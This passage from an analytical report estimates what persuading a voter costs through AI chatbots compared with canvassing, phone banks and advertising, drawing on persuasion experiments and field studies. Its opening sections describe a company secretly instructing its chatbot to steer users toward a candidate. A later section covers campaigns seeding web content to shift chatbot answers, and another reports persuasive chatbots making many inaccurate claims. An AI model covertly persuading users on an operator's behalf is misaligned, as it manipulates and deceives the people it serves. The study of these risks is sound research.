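A more forceful chatbot would be more persuasive, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not send significantly fewer messages during the study, but they were paid to use the chatbot regularly, which could have hidden a loss of interest. The formula leaves out this possible loss of customers. If stealth persuasion wins over one user in a hundred and drives one in a hundred away, the company loses a customer for every voter it gains.

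The computing, by contrast, costs very little. The hidden instruction is about 190 tokens, and people in the stealth group averaged 65 conversations. If the model replied four times per conversation, processing the instruction would cost about half a cent per person over the eight weeks at Haiku's list price. If one person in a hundred were persuaded, that would be about 50 cents per persuaded person. Stealth persuasion is therefore limited less by money than by how often users give the model an opening and how much persuasion they will tolerate.

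### Small effects on very large audiences

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. Suppose 100 million American voters use a chatbot whose owner secretly instructs it to promote a candidate. If it persuaded 1% of them, that would be a million people.

That figure is too high. The chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person already believed, but a company promoting one candidate would spend much of its effort on that candidate's existing supporters. If the electorate were evenly divided, only 50 million users would be left to win over, and 1% of them is 500,000.

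Elections also come up less often than money. Only 0.74% of conversations on the researchers' platform concerned the midterms, while the stealth chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4%. If the effect shrank in proportion, the total would fall to about 110,000. This adjustment is uncertain, since extra arguments made no measurable difference in the experiment. People also usually hold firmer views on candidates than on basic income, which would reduce the effect further.

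A state with 3% of the chatbot's users would have about 3,300 of those 110,000 persuaded voters. If all of them switched sides and voted, the margin would change by 6,600 votes. That would have reversed the 537-vote result in Florida in 2000, but it would not change most statewide elections. The true effect could also be zero or negative, since the experiment's confidence interval, applied to the 50 million people, runs from 800,000 voters lost to 1.85 million gained.

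The company would still persuade voters cheaply if the central estimate were right. Adding the instruction to all 100 million users' conversations for eight weeks would cost about $500,000 at Haiku's price, or $4.50 per persuaded voter. The campaign in the invented example, which paid $300 per persuaded voter, would have to spend $33 million to persuade as many people.

A company might do better by waiting for people to ask about the election. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections and voting made up only 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. But at that rate, users who each have 65 conversations in eight weeks would average about one election conversation for every three users, so a large minority could ask at least once. The head of the National Conference on Citizenship estimates that 25% of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about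 a candidate while deciding how to vote, according to an October 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*.

These voters start the political conversation themselves, so the chatbot can make a full argument without changing the subject. If a quarter of the 100 million users asked about politics, and the chatbot moved them by the 2.1 points that Lin and colleagues recorded for their pro-Harris chatbot, it would persuade about 525,000 people, before any discount for weaker effects outside the experiment. That is nearly five times the estimate for stealth persuasion, and it is based on an issue much more like a real election.

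Open argument is easier to detect, though. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, it raised people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for stealth. Outsiders could also detect it by regularly asking chatbots the same political questions and checking whether the answers change. The people who ask about politics also tend to be the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

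A company determined to persuade its users might have a larger effect than the experiment found. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train the model to be more persuasive. Participants had known the service for only about four weeks and were aware that they might encounter persuasive material, so they may have trusted it less than people trust a chatbot they have used for years.

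### Writing for other companies' chatbots

Campaigns can reach the same audience by changing what chatbots find when they search the web. Consultants call this generative engine optimization, after search engine optimization, the older practice of getting websites to rank highly in search results. The Jerusalem Post describes a proposal that a Texas firm, Visigent, prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The firm would create hundreds of policy pages for chatbots to read and buy placements on websites they already cite. It would then track the chatbots' answers and keep revising the material until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. His campaign did not respond to requests for comment.

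Fees for such work range from hundreds of dollars a month for basic monitoring to tens of thousands for consulting and paid placements. The fee does not depend directly on how many voters ask, so the cost per voter can be very low. If a campaign paid $20,000 a month for three months and a million voters in the state asked chatbots about the race, it would spend 6 cents on each of them. A conversation by text would cost at least ten times as much at any of the rates above.

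Some ways of getting chatbots to notice a candidate cost almost nothing. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board whose race chatbots did not seem to recognize. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, so that the site would list the race. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports that chatbots constantly cited California's official page of candidate statements during the state's primary, but only one of the four candidates for governor whom practitioners tracked had submitted a statement.

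The campaign gives up control in exchange for the low price. A texting bot works from the campaign's own material, but a commercial chatbot may put that material next to an opponent's or criticize it. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of Georgia's Senate race in which chatbots repeatedly cited Democrat Jon Ossoff's website because its issue pages were detailed and clearly labelled. On economic issues, though, the study found an advantage for Republicans. It measured what chatbots cited and said, but not how anyone voted. The 6 cents buys a chance to influence a chatbot's answer, and nobody can yet convert it into a cost per persuaded voter without an estimate of how those answers affect votes.

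## Estimating how far a conversation moves a voter

Published estimates of how far a chatbot moves people range from under 2 points to more than 26. Most of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers asked about, whose answers they averaged and what they compared the chatbot with. Few experiments measure E itself, which the formula defines as the immediate change in the share of people who support the advocated side.

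### Votes for candidates

Lin and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment before three national elections, with 2,306 participants in the United States in 2024, 1,530 in Canada in 2025 and 2,118 in Poland in 2025. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot promoting one of the two leading candidates. In Canada and Poland, the chatbot argued about the policy issue the participant had named as most important.

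*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that when American conversations focused on policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on the 100-point preference scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Science News, cited earlier, attributed the larger shift to the pro-Trump chatbot. Waldron is more likely to be right, because Waldron wrote for Cornell University, where the study's senior authors work. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

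The gaps in voting intention between people who talked to opposing chatbots are more useful here. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each would have moved voting intention by about half the gap.

| Candidate | Gap between the two chatbots in the share intending to vote for the candidate | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, US | 3.1 points | 1.5 |
| Trump, US | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Carney, Canada | 8.4 | 4.2 |
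| Poilievre, Canada | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Trzaskowski, Poland, first round | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| Nawrocki, Poland, first round | 6.3 | 3.1 |

Halving may understate the effect somewhat. People who talked to the candidate's own chatbot shifted by 1.4 to 2.1 points in the United States and 5.0 to 7.2 points in Canada, although these before-and-after changes are weaker evidence.

These results also reduce the earlier concern about rating scales, because preferences and voting intentions moved together. The gap in candidate preference was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland, close to most of the gaps in voting intention. An analyst with only a scale result for a candidate can treat one point as roughly one voter in a hundred, provided they state that assumption with the estimate.

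In the peer review file for their paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers suggest that Americans moved so much less because they had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris, so new facts made less difference. A ballot-measure experiment in Massachusetts fits this explanation. In the week before the 2024 vote on legalising psychedelics, the researchers assigned 193 people without extreme views to a chatbot arguing for or against the measure. The two groups ended up 22.7 points apart on a 100-point scale, about eight times the gap in the presidential experiment.

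### Opinions on policies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. In the average condition, they moved 9.4 points more than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

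News coverage tends to report the last of these figures. Waldron, for example, quotes David Rand on a shift of "a striking 25 percentage points" among opposition voters. That figure applies only to opponents, on policy questions, with a chatbot that the researchers had optimised to persuade. A campaign whose conversations also reach supporters and undecided voters would need to use the lower figure.

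The study also found that a chatbot can be persuasive without being large. Training a model with ten times as much computing added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent the reply it picked. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o.

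Generating twelve drafts of each reply in the long exchange priced earlier would cost about 1.4 cents at Claude Haiku 5.5's output price, plus the cost of scoring the drafts. That is a small addition for a campaign that pays $3 to get a voter talking.

The 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues comes closer to E, because it measures the share of people who support a policy. In August 2025, 12,988 people took part in an experiment on two issues, with a control group that saw an unrelated video or a blank page. Four chatbots raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. They raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement.

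The second comparison is weaker because the minimum-wage video failed to load. The researchers instead used the 9.7-point result for an advertisement in their previous study and reweighted it to match the new participants, which lowered it to 5.9 points. Without the reweighting, the chatbots' lead would be 3.9 points instead of 7.7. It seems safe to say that chatbots beat the advertisements on these two issues, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

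In November 2025, the researchers tested newer models on 6,157 people. The effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, so the results apply only to opponents. We therefore cannot tell from a comparison with the August results whether newer models persuade better.

### AI against expert persuaders

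*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Three measured opinions on ten British policy questions, using a 0–100 scale and a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

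| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 crowd workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their gain of 1.0 point after coaching was not statistically significant. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group that person belonged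 to.

The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. But in the experiment they typed to strangers, and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared text. The 5.9-point lead is therefore weak evidence of how AI would compare with canvassers who talk to people on the doorstep.

The AI normally replied almost instantly with 294 words. When the researchers held it to about 50 words after a minute and a half, roughly the pace of the coached debaters, its lead over them fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

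Campaign bots that use text messages also keep their replies short. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies cut its effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%, so a texting campaign that borrows E from an experiment with long replies may need to lower it by a similar proportion. The reduction could be smaller, since a texting bot can still reply at once.

Longer texts may be worth the extra delivery cost. Suppose a campaign pays $3.30 to get a voter to reply and 1.5 cents per text segment. With six AI replies of 50 words each, the conversation would cost about $3.57 in total, and with six of 294 words, $4.38. The longer version costs 23% more but, on these results, has a 43% larger effect. This assumes people will read 294-word texts on their phones as carefully as paid study participants did.

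### Why longer replies persuade more

The best-supported explanation for why AI conversations are more persuasive is that they contain more facts, or at least more statements that sound like facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers restricted it. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. A 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues had found a similar pattern. Telling models to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to moral values, or to use the sympathetic listening known as deep canvassing, were less persuasive than the simple instruction.

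The claims don't have to be true to persuade. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 study, an estimated 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, so a campaign that insisted on accuracy might lose little persuasive power if it had enough true claims to make.

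Lin and colleagues tested the explanation by forbidding some chatbots to use facts. In Canada, intentions to vote for Poilievre rose 2.5 points after conversations under this ban, compared with 7.2 points without it. But the instruction also banned reason and critical thinking, which one referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* called "extremely lobotomizing". The smaller rise may therefore be partly due to the chatbots becoming worse at conversation generally.

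Chen and colleagues pose a more serious challenge. They used the same fact-heavy instruction as the 2025 study and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In their transcripts, heavy use of sources and numbers was not clearly associated with persuasion, while suggesting concrete action was. Although these associations are not causal evidence, the experiment does show that the instruction made GPT-5 less persuasive. More information seems to help on average across many models, but an analyst still needs evidence on the particular model and instructions a campaign uses.

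### One good message or a conversation

If information accounts for most of the persuasion, a single well-written message might persuade nearly as well as a conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found this in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024, they used GPT-4 to try to persuade 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about politics in schools. Some people read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their background and views. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or interviewed them about their own reasons for changing their mind. Nearly all the treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message.

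In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4.5, conversation was 52% more persuasive.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of format, so they checked that the core arguments were much the same in every condition. The interviewing chatbot, which offered no arguments of its own, was often the least persuasive. In the British study, by contrast, a nine-minute conversation had room for many more claims than 200 words did. A conversation may persuade better mainly because it gets people to read more.

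Argyle and colleagues could also easily have missed an advantage of the size found in Britain. They designed their study to detect differences of 2 points or more, and a 41–52% gain on an effect of 2.5 to 4 points is only 1 to 2 points.

Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points in the 2025 study, and removing most personalisation made no significant difference in Poland. A campaign therefore has little reason to pay for detailed personal data to improve the argument, although the data may still help it decide whom to contact. If a single message has about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, the conversation is the better buy only when it costs less than about 1.5 times as much as getting someone to read the message.

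### Changing minds and prompting action

A campaign wants votes, and opinions are only an imperfect guide to them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, that measured both opinions and actions. Chatbots tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Compared with a neutral conversation, the chatbots raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

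The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it had the smallest effect on signatures of the eight strategies, at 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the techniques had the largest, at 23.7 points.

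There were only eight strategies, and all of them raised signing by similar amounts, which left little variation for opinions to predict. The correlations also compare versions of the chatbot rather than individual people, so a person who changes their mind may still be more likely to act. But the correlations show that ranking chatbots by their effect on opinion may be a poor way to tell which one gets people to act.

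This may be because, in the same study, opinion changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did. The 19.7 points therefore include mobilisation as well as persuasion and should not go into E.

Similarly, persuading someone to donate once may not make them give more later. In the fourth experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues), participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much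 they gave.

Voting expresses an opinion, but it also requires an action, as signing a petition does. A regular voter who changes their mind will probably vote accordingly without further prompting, but an occasional voter may not. Effects on voting intentions are therefore a better basis for estimating E among regular voters than among occasional ones.

### How much is left by election day

Several experiments found that fairly similar shares of the persuasive effect last about a month. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the earlier immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, 38% remained after five weeks.

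Lin and colleagues estimated that 34% of the change in candidate preference lasted more than a month. The figures were 50% for intention to vote for Harris and 63% for intention to vote for Trump. To get these estimates, they checked how well each person's immediate change predicted the change still present at follow-up. This method is more precise than comparing the two groups again, but it counts any change a person kept, whatever caused it. In the direct comparison, the remaining effect on candidate preference was 26% of the original and not distinguishable from zero. When the researchers assumed that the effect had vanished among the 16% of people who did not return, their main estimate fell from 34% to 25%.

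The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments answered the same questions again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. For the AI, D is therefore about 0.15, with a range of 0.03 to 0.26 based on the confidence interval.

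Taken together, these results suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then much more slowly. If 39% survived each month, less than one ten-thousandth would be left after ten months. A curve that passes through both points is

D ≈ 0.39 × t^(−0.42)

where t is the number of months since the conversation. It gives about 0.25 at three months. This is only a rough guide, because the two points come from different models and participants, and it should not be used for conversations less than a month before the vote, where these experiments have no follow-up data.

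A campaign could try to make up for the loss by talking to the same people again. It is not yet known whether this works, but the covert persuasion experiment described earlier found no clear sign that effects built up over eight weeks.

### Values to put into the formula

The values for E below are shares of people, and each applies to a different kind of contest. The values for D depend mainly on timing.

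| Term | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E, low | 0.015 | US presidential race: roughly 1 to 2 points in voting intentions in the study by Lin and colleagues |
| E, middle | 0.05 | National races in Canada and Poland: half the gap between opposing chatbots was 3 to 5 points, and before-and-after changes in Canada were 5 to 7 |
| E, high | 0.20 | A policy on which many people can still change sides: the average for four chatbots on immigration in the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues |
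| D, low | 0.15 | About ten months before the vote, from the 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues |
| D, middle | 0.4 | About a month before the vote, where most estimates fall between 0.34 and 0.42 |
| D, high | 0.6 | Near the top of the range for voting intentions after a month, and plausible for conversations in the last two weeks |

The low value for E comes from models available in 2024. Doubling it to 0.03 would reasonably allow for improvement since then. The 0.08 in the invented example at the start is too high for a presidential race but plausible for a less familiar contest.

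Before any field discount, the low values imply one persuaded voter per 440 conversations, the middle values one per 50, and the high values one per 8. An analyst should choose the value of E that matches the contest, because an average of results for a presidential candidate and a tuition policy would not be accurate for either.

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for pay, and gave the chatbot several minutes of attention. Those in the study by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The field discount, F, already covers such differences from a real campaign, so also lowering E because participants were unusually attentive would make the same correction twice.

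Using an immediate result without D and applying a result about a little-known policy to a famous politician are more common mistakes, and the errors multiply when someone makes both. For example, someone who applied the 26.5-point figure for opponents on British policy issues to an American presidential race ten months away would expect to persuade one voter in every four conversations, while the low values in the table suggest one in every 440.

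## Finding what canvassing, phone banks and advertisements cost per vote

Whether a chatbot is a cheap way to persuade voters depends on what campaigns pay for the same result using other methods. Researchers have tested doorstep visits, phone calls and advertisements in hundreds of field experiments. But "cost per vote" can mean several things, and most of the familiar figures don't measure the cost of persuasion.

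### What "cost per vote" counts

Green and Gerber's *Get Out the Vote*, a guide to campaign tactics now in its fifth edition, is the usual source for these costs. Brookings' 2018 edition estimates how many votes each tactic produces per dollar by raising turnout. In 2004, Donald Green told activists that canvassing raised turnout by 7 to 12 percentage points and cost about $19 per vote, according to Roll Call's *Want Higher Turnout?*. Direct mail and some phone banks cost up to $200 per vote. These figures are all for getting people to vote, not for changing their minds.

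Advertising studies often count net votes, meaning the change in a candidate's margin. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so $100 per net vote means $200 per persuaded voter if the whole effect comes from switching.

Other figures are averages over everyone who voted. The *2022 Midterms Cost Per Vote Analysis* from AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, reports $27 per vote for Democrats in races rated likely Democratic and $41 in races that leaned Democratic. AdImpact seems to divide spending by the votes a party received. Most of those voters would have voted the same way without seeing an advertisement, so the result doesn't measure what one more vote costs.

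### The price of a conversation with a person

On Green's 2004 figures, a vote cost $19 and each conversation raised turnout by 7 to 12 percentage points, so a conversation cost between $1.33 and $2.28. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 75% since then, so the same conversation would cost about $2.30 to $4 today.

That is probably too low. At $20 an hour, a canvasser would have to complete five to nine conversations an hour to keep the cost in that range. The Wisconsin canvassers described earlier reached only 20% of the voters they tried, so five to nine conversations would take 25 to 43 attempts an hour.

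CallHub, which sells campaign software, gives a much higher estimate of 25 to 50 hours of work per additional vote. It also cites a 2024 analysis by Mann and Haenschen, which found that canvassing raised turnout by about 2.5 points in high-profile elections and over 8 points in low-profile local ones. At 2.5 points, a campaign needs 40 conversations to gain one vote, so each conversation takes 38 to 75 minutes, including the time spent on doors nobody opens. At $20 an hour, each conversation costs $12.50 to $25. This estimate is rough because the hours and the effect may come from different campaigns. A range of $4 to $25 covers both methods.

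Phone calls are cheaper. As calculated earlier, an answered call costs 80 cents if one person in twenty picks up. A caller who earns $20 an hour and has ten conversations in that time adds $2, for a total of $2.80 per conversation. The answer rate, wage and pace are all assumptions. CallHub reports that volunteer phone banks raise turnout by 1 to 3 percentage points. If paid callers did as well, each additional voter would cost $93 to $280. With volunteers, the campaign would pay only for the calls, or $27 to $80 per additional voter.

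### Why persuasion can have no maximum price

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), which combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies. The new studies followed door-to-door canvassers from the organisation Working America in 2015 and 2016.

In the randomised experiments, voters first completed an online survey on many subjects, so they had little reason to connect it with the canvassers who came later. Canvassers gave some voters a persuasive message and others an unrelated one. The organisation then surveyed the people from both groups who had answered the door. This measures the effect of a completed conversation, so it can be compared directly with the cost of one.

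Their best guess was that campaigns persuaded about one voter in 800 across all types of contact in the last two months of a general election. The most optimistic reading of the evidence was one in 175. Personal contact alone, by phone or at the door, had an average effect of 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

The table shows what that range means for a campaign that pays $10 per conversation.

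| Effect of a conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|
| 1.66 points (top of the interval) | $602 |
| 0.58 points (central estimate) | $1,724 |
| 0.1 points | $10,000 |
| 0.01 points | $100,000 |
| Zero or less | No amount of money is enough |

The cost per persuaded voter rises without limit as the effect of canvassing approaches zero. The interval for that effect includes zero, so the evidence suggests a minimum cost of about $600 but no maximum. A single figure of $1,724 would be a misleading summary, even though the arithmetic is correct.

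Averaging costs across studies makes the problem worse. If one study finds an effect of 1 percentage point and another finds −1, dividing a cost of $10 by each effect gives $1,000 and −$1,000 per vote. The average is zero, which would mean persuasion is free. It is safer to calculate persuaded voters per $1,000, which analysts can average and compare without trouble. Here that figure is 0.58, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

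These experiments took place in real campaigns, and most measured preferences close to the election, so their results already include the field discount and most of the decay. Applying F and D to them would count both losses twice.

Poor canvassing probably doesn't explain the small persuasive effects. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's visits raised turnout by nearly 2 points, 43% more than Green and Gerber's 2015 review would predict. Yet its visits there that autumn had no detectable effect on whom people supported for president or senator. The older turnout estimates are also out of date. The $19 price was based on effects of 7 to 12 points, while the predicted effect in North Carolina was only about 1.4 points. At 1.4 points, even a $4 conversation costs $286 per additional voter.

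### When conversations do persuade

Kalla and Broockman argue that contact does little in a general election because voters already know each candidate's party and have heard most of the arguments. Contact should then work better when there are no party labels to go by or the arguments are new, and the evidence mostly fits. In ballot-measure campaigns, which have no party labels, the average effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. At $10 per conversation, that is about $310 per persuaded voter, and this time the interval gives a maximum, about $700. The average for primaries was higher, at 4.5 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4.

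Early contact can also look effective when its effect doesn't last. In late August and early September 2016, Working America's visits raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by the equivalent of about 6 points. The effect had disappeared by election day, and later visits had no detectable effect even at first. At $10 a conversation, an analyst who used only the first measurement would have calculated a cost of $167 per persuaded voter, although the campaign may have gained no votes.

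A campaign may win more votes per conversation by finding the few voters it can persuade. Working America used its early experiments to choose whom to visit later. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polling and intuition. At $10 per conversation, that is about $180 per extra vote, before the cost of the experiments. But the estimate comes from a weaker, non-randomised comparison, and Kalla and Broockman warn that their few positive results could be flukes.

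Canvassing also seems to have worked in at least one general election outside the United States. Vincent Pons found that door-to-door visits in the 2012 French presidential election increased the Socialist candidate's vote share, partly by persuading right-wing voters.

Longer conversations have had more lasting effects, though on a different kind of question. *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested ten-minute doorstep conversations in South Florida in which canvassers encouraged voters to consider the perspective of transgender people. The conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months and increased support for a non-discrimination law.

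Their later experiments, published in 2020 and covering nearly 7,000 voters, help explain why. Conversations about immigration that used only arguments had no detectable effect. When canvassers also listened without judgment and exchanged personal stories with the voter, attitudes shifted by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. That equals about 4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, by the conversion Kalla and Broockman use in their review. At $25 per conversation, persuading one person would cost roughly $625.

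That is still not the cost of a vote for a candidate, because the experiments dealt with prejudice and policy, where party labels matter less and people have usually heard fewer counterarguments. They show that listening improves a conversation on those subjects, but not that it would change many votes for president. The technique also may not carry over to chatbots, which were less persuasive in the British experiments when told to use it.

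### What advertisements add

An advertisement can have a much smaller effect than a conversation and still cost less per vote, because it costs so little to show. But small effects are hard to measure precisely, so estimates of the cost per vote are very uncertain.

*The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential election. The effects were small regardless of sender, viewer or message. Large effects in opposite directions were not cancelling each other out, so a campaign could not expect to multiply its return simply by showing the same advertisements to one party's voters or by switching from promotion to attack.

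One objection to experiments like these is that a single advertisement is too little exposure. A pollster compared this to feeding someone one potato chip and checking whether their health had changed. Two large studies of the 2020 election address the objection by testing weeks or months of advertising.

A left-leaning group called Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on online advertisements against Donald Trump in five battleground states. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared turnout among voters Acronym targeted with turnout in a randomly chosen group it left out. The people Acronym reached saw an average of 754 advertisements. Average turnout did not change detectably. It rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, but neither estimate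 was precise.

The study gives a cost of $4.46 per voter, but that covers only the roughly 60% of targeted voters whom Facebook could match to accounts. The turnout effects are averages over everyone Acronym targeted, matched or not, so a cost per additional voter has to use the cost per targeted voter, which is $2.68. That works out to about $670 per additional voter among Biden leaners, some of whom would have voted for Trump. Aggarwal and colleagues had no data on whom people voted for, so their study cannot provide a cost per persuaded voter.

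The second study, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), did measure vote choice. The researchers worked with Meta to remove all political advertisements from randomly chosen users' feeds for the six weeks before the election. This had no detectable effect on votes, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The central estimate was that seeing the Facebook advertisements gained a party 0.020 net votes per person, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.042.

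To calculate the cost per net vote, Allcott and colleagues had to decide which advertisements counted as presidential. Under a broad definition, a party had spent $1.39 more than its opponent on each of its own supporters, which implies a cost of $71. Under a narrow definition, the difference was 54 cents, which implies $27. The interval around each estimate includes an effect of zero, so neither cost has an upper limit. The cost could be as low as $33 even under the broad definition.

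These prices also cover advertisements with aims other than persuasion. People mostly saw advertisements from their own party, and only 26% of the presidential advertisements they saw were meant to persuade, and 46% asked for donations. A campaign that bought only persuasive advertisements for undecided voters might get a very different return.

Earlier experiments do little to narrow the range. Allcott and colleagues compared their results with five other studies of digital advertising, none of which found an effect clearly different from zero. In one of these, a 2018 Florida experiment, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) estimated with reasonably high precision that the advertisements had a small effect on Democratic vote share. But the advertisements reached so few people that the results are compatible with anything from 16 votes lost to 15 gained per thousand views. At the $25.10 per thousand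 views that Allcott and colleagues used, 15 votes would cost $1.70 each. An experiment can therefore show that a small campaign barely affected an election while providing almost no information about its cost per vote.

Advertisement prices also vary. Acronym's spending works out to about $5.90 per thousand views, less than a quarter of the average in the Meta study, even though both covered the same election and Acronym also bought space on Facebook and Instagram.

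Allcott and colleagues cite Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate that television advertising costs $170 per net vote in presidential elections. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2021) concluded that television works mainly through persuasion, and found much larger effects in lower-profile races between 2000 and 2018. The $170 figure is therefore probably too high for a race for state treasurer. Chen and colleagues' figure of about $100 per persuaded voter for video advertisements comes from survey experiments, so it should not be compared directly with any of these field results.

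### Prices from election records

Researchers can also estimate the price of a vote by comparing how much candidates spent with how many votes they won, without testing any particular tactic. *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote* (Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte, 2020) does this for French legislative elections from 1993 to 2017 and British general elections from 1997 to 2017.

To find the cost per vote, they estimated how votes varied with every party's spending in a district. They then calculated how many more votes a party would have gained if all its candidates had spent slightly more and other parties' spending had not changed, and divided the extra money by the extra votes.

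| Party | Price of one more vote |
|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats, UK | €2–5 |
| Labour and Conservatives, UK | €4–8 |
| Main right-wing party, France | €7–11 |
| Greens, France | €9–19 |
| Socialists, France | €11–21 |
| UK Independence Party | €5–52 |
| Communists, France | €27–59 |
| National Front, France | €29–93 |

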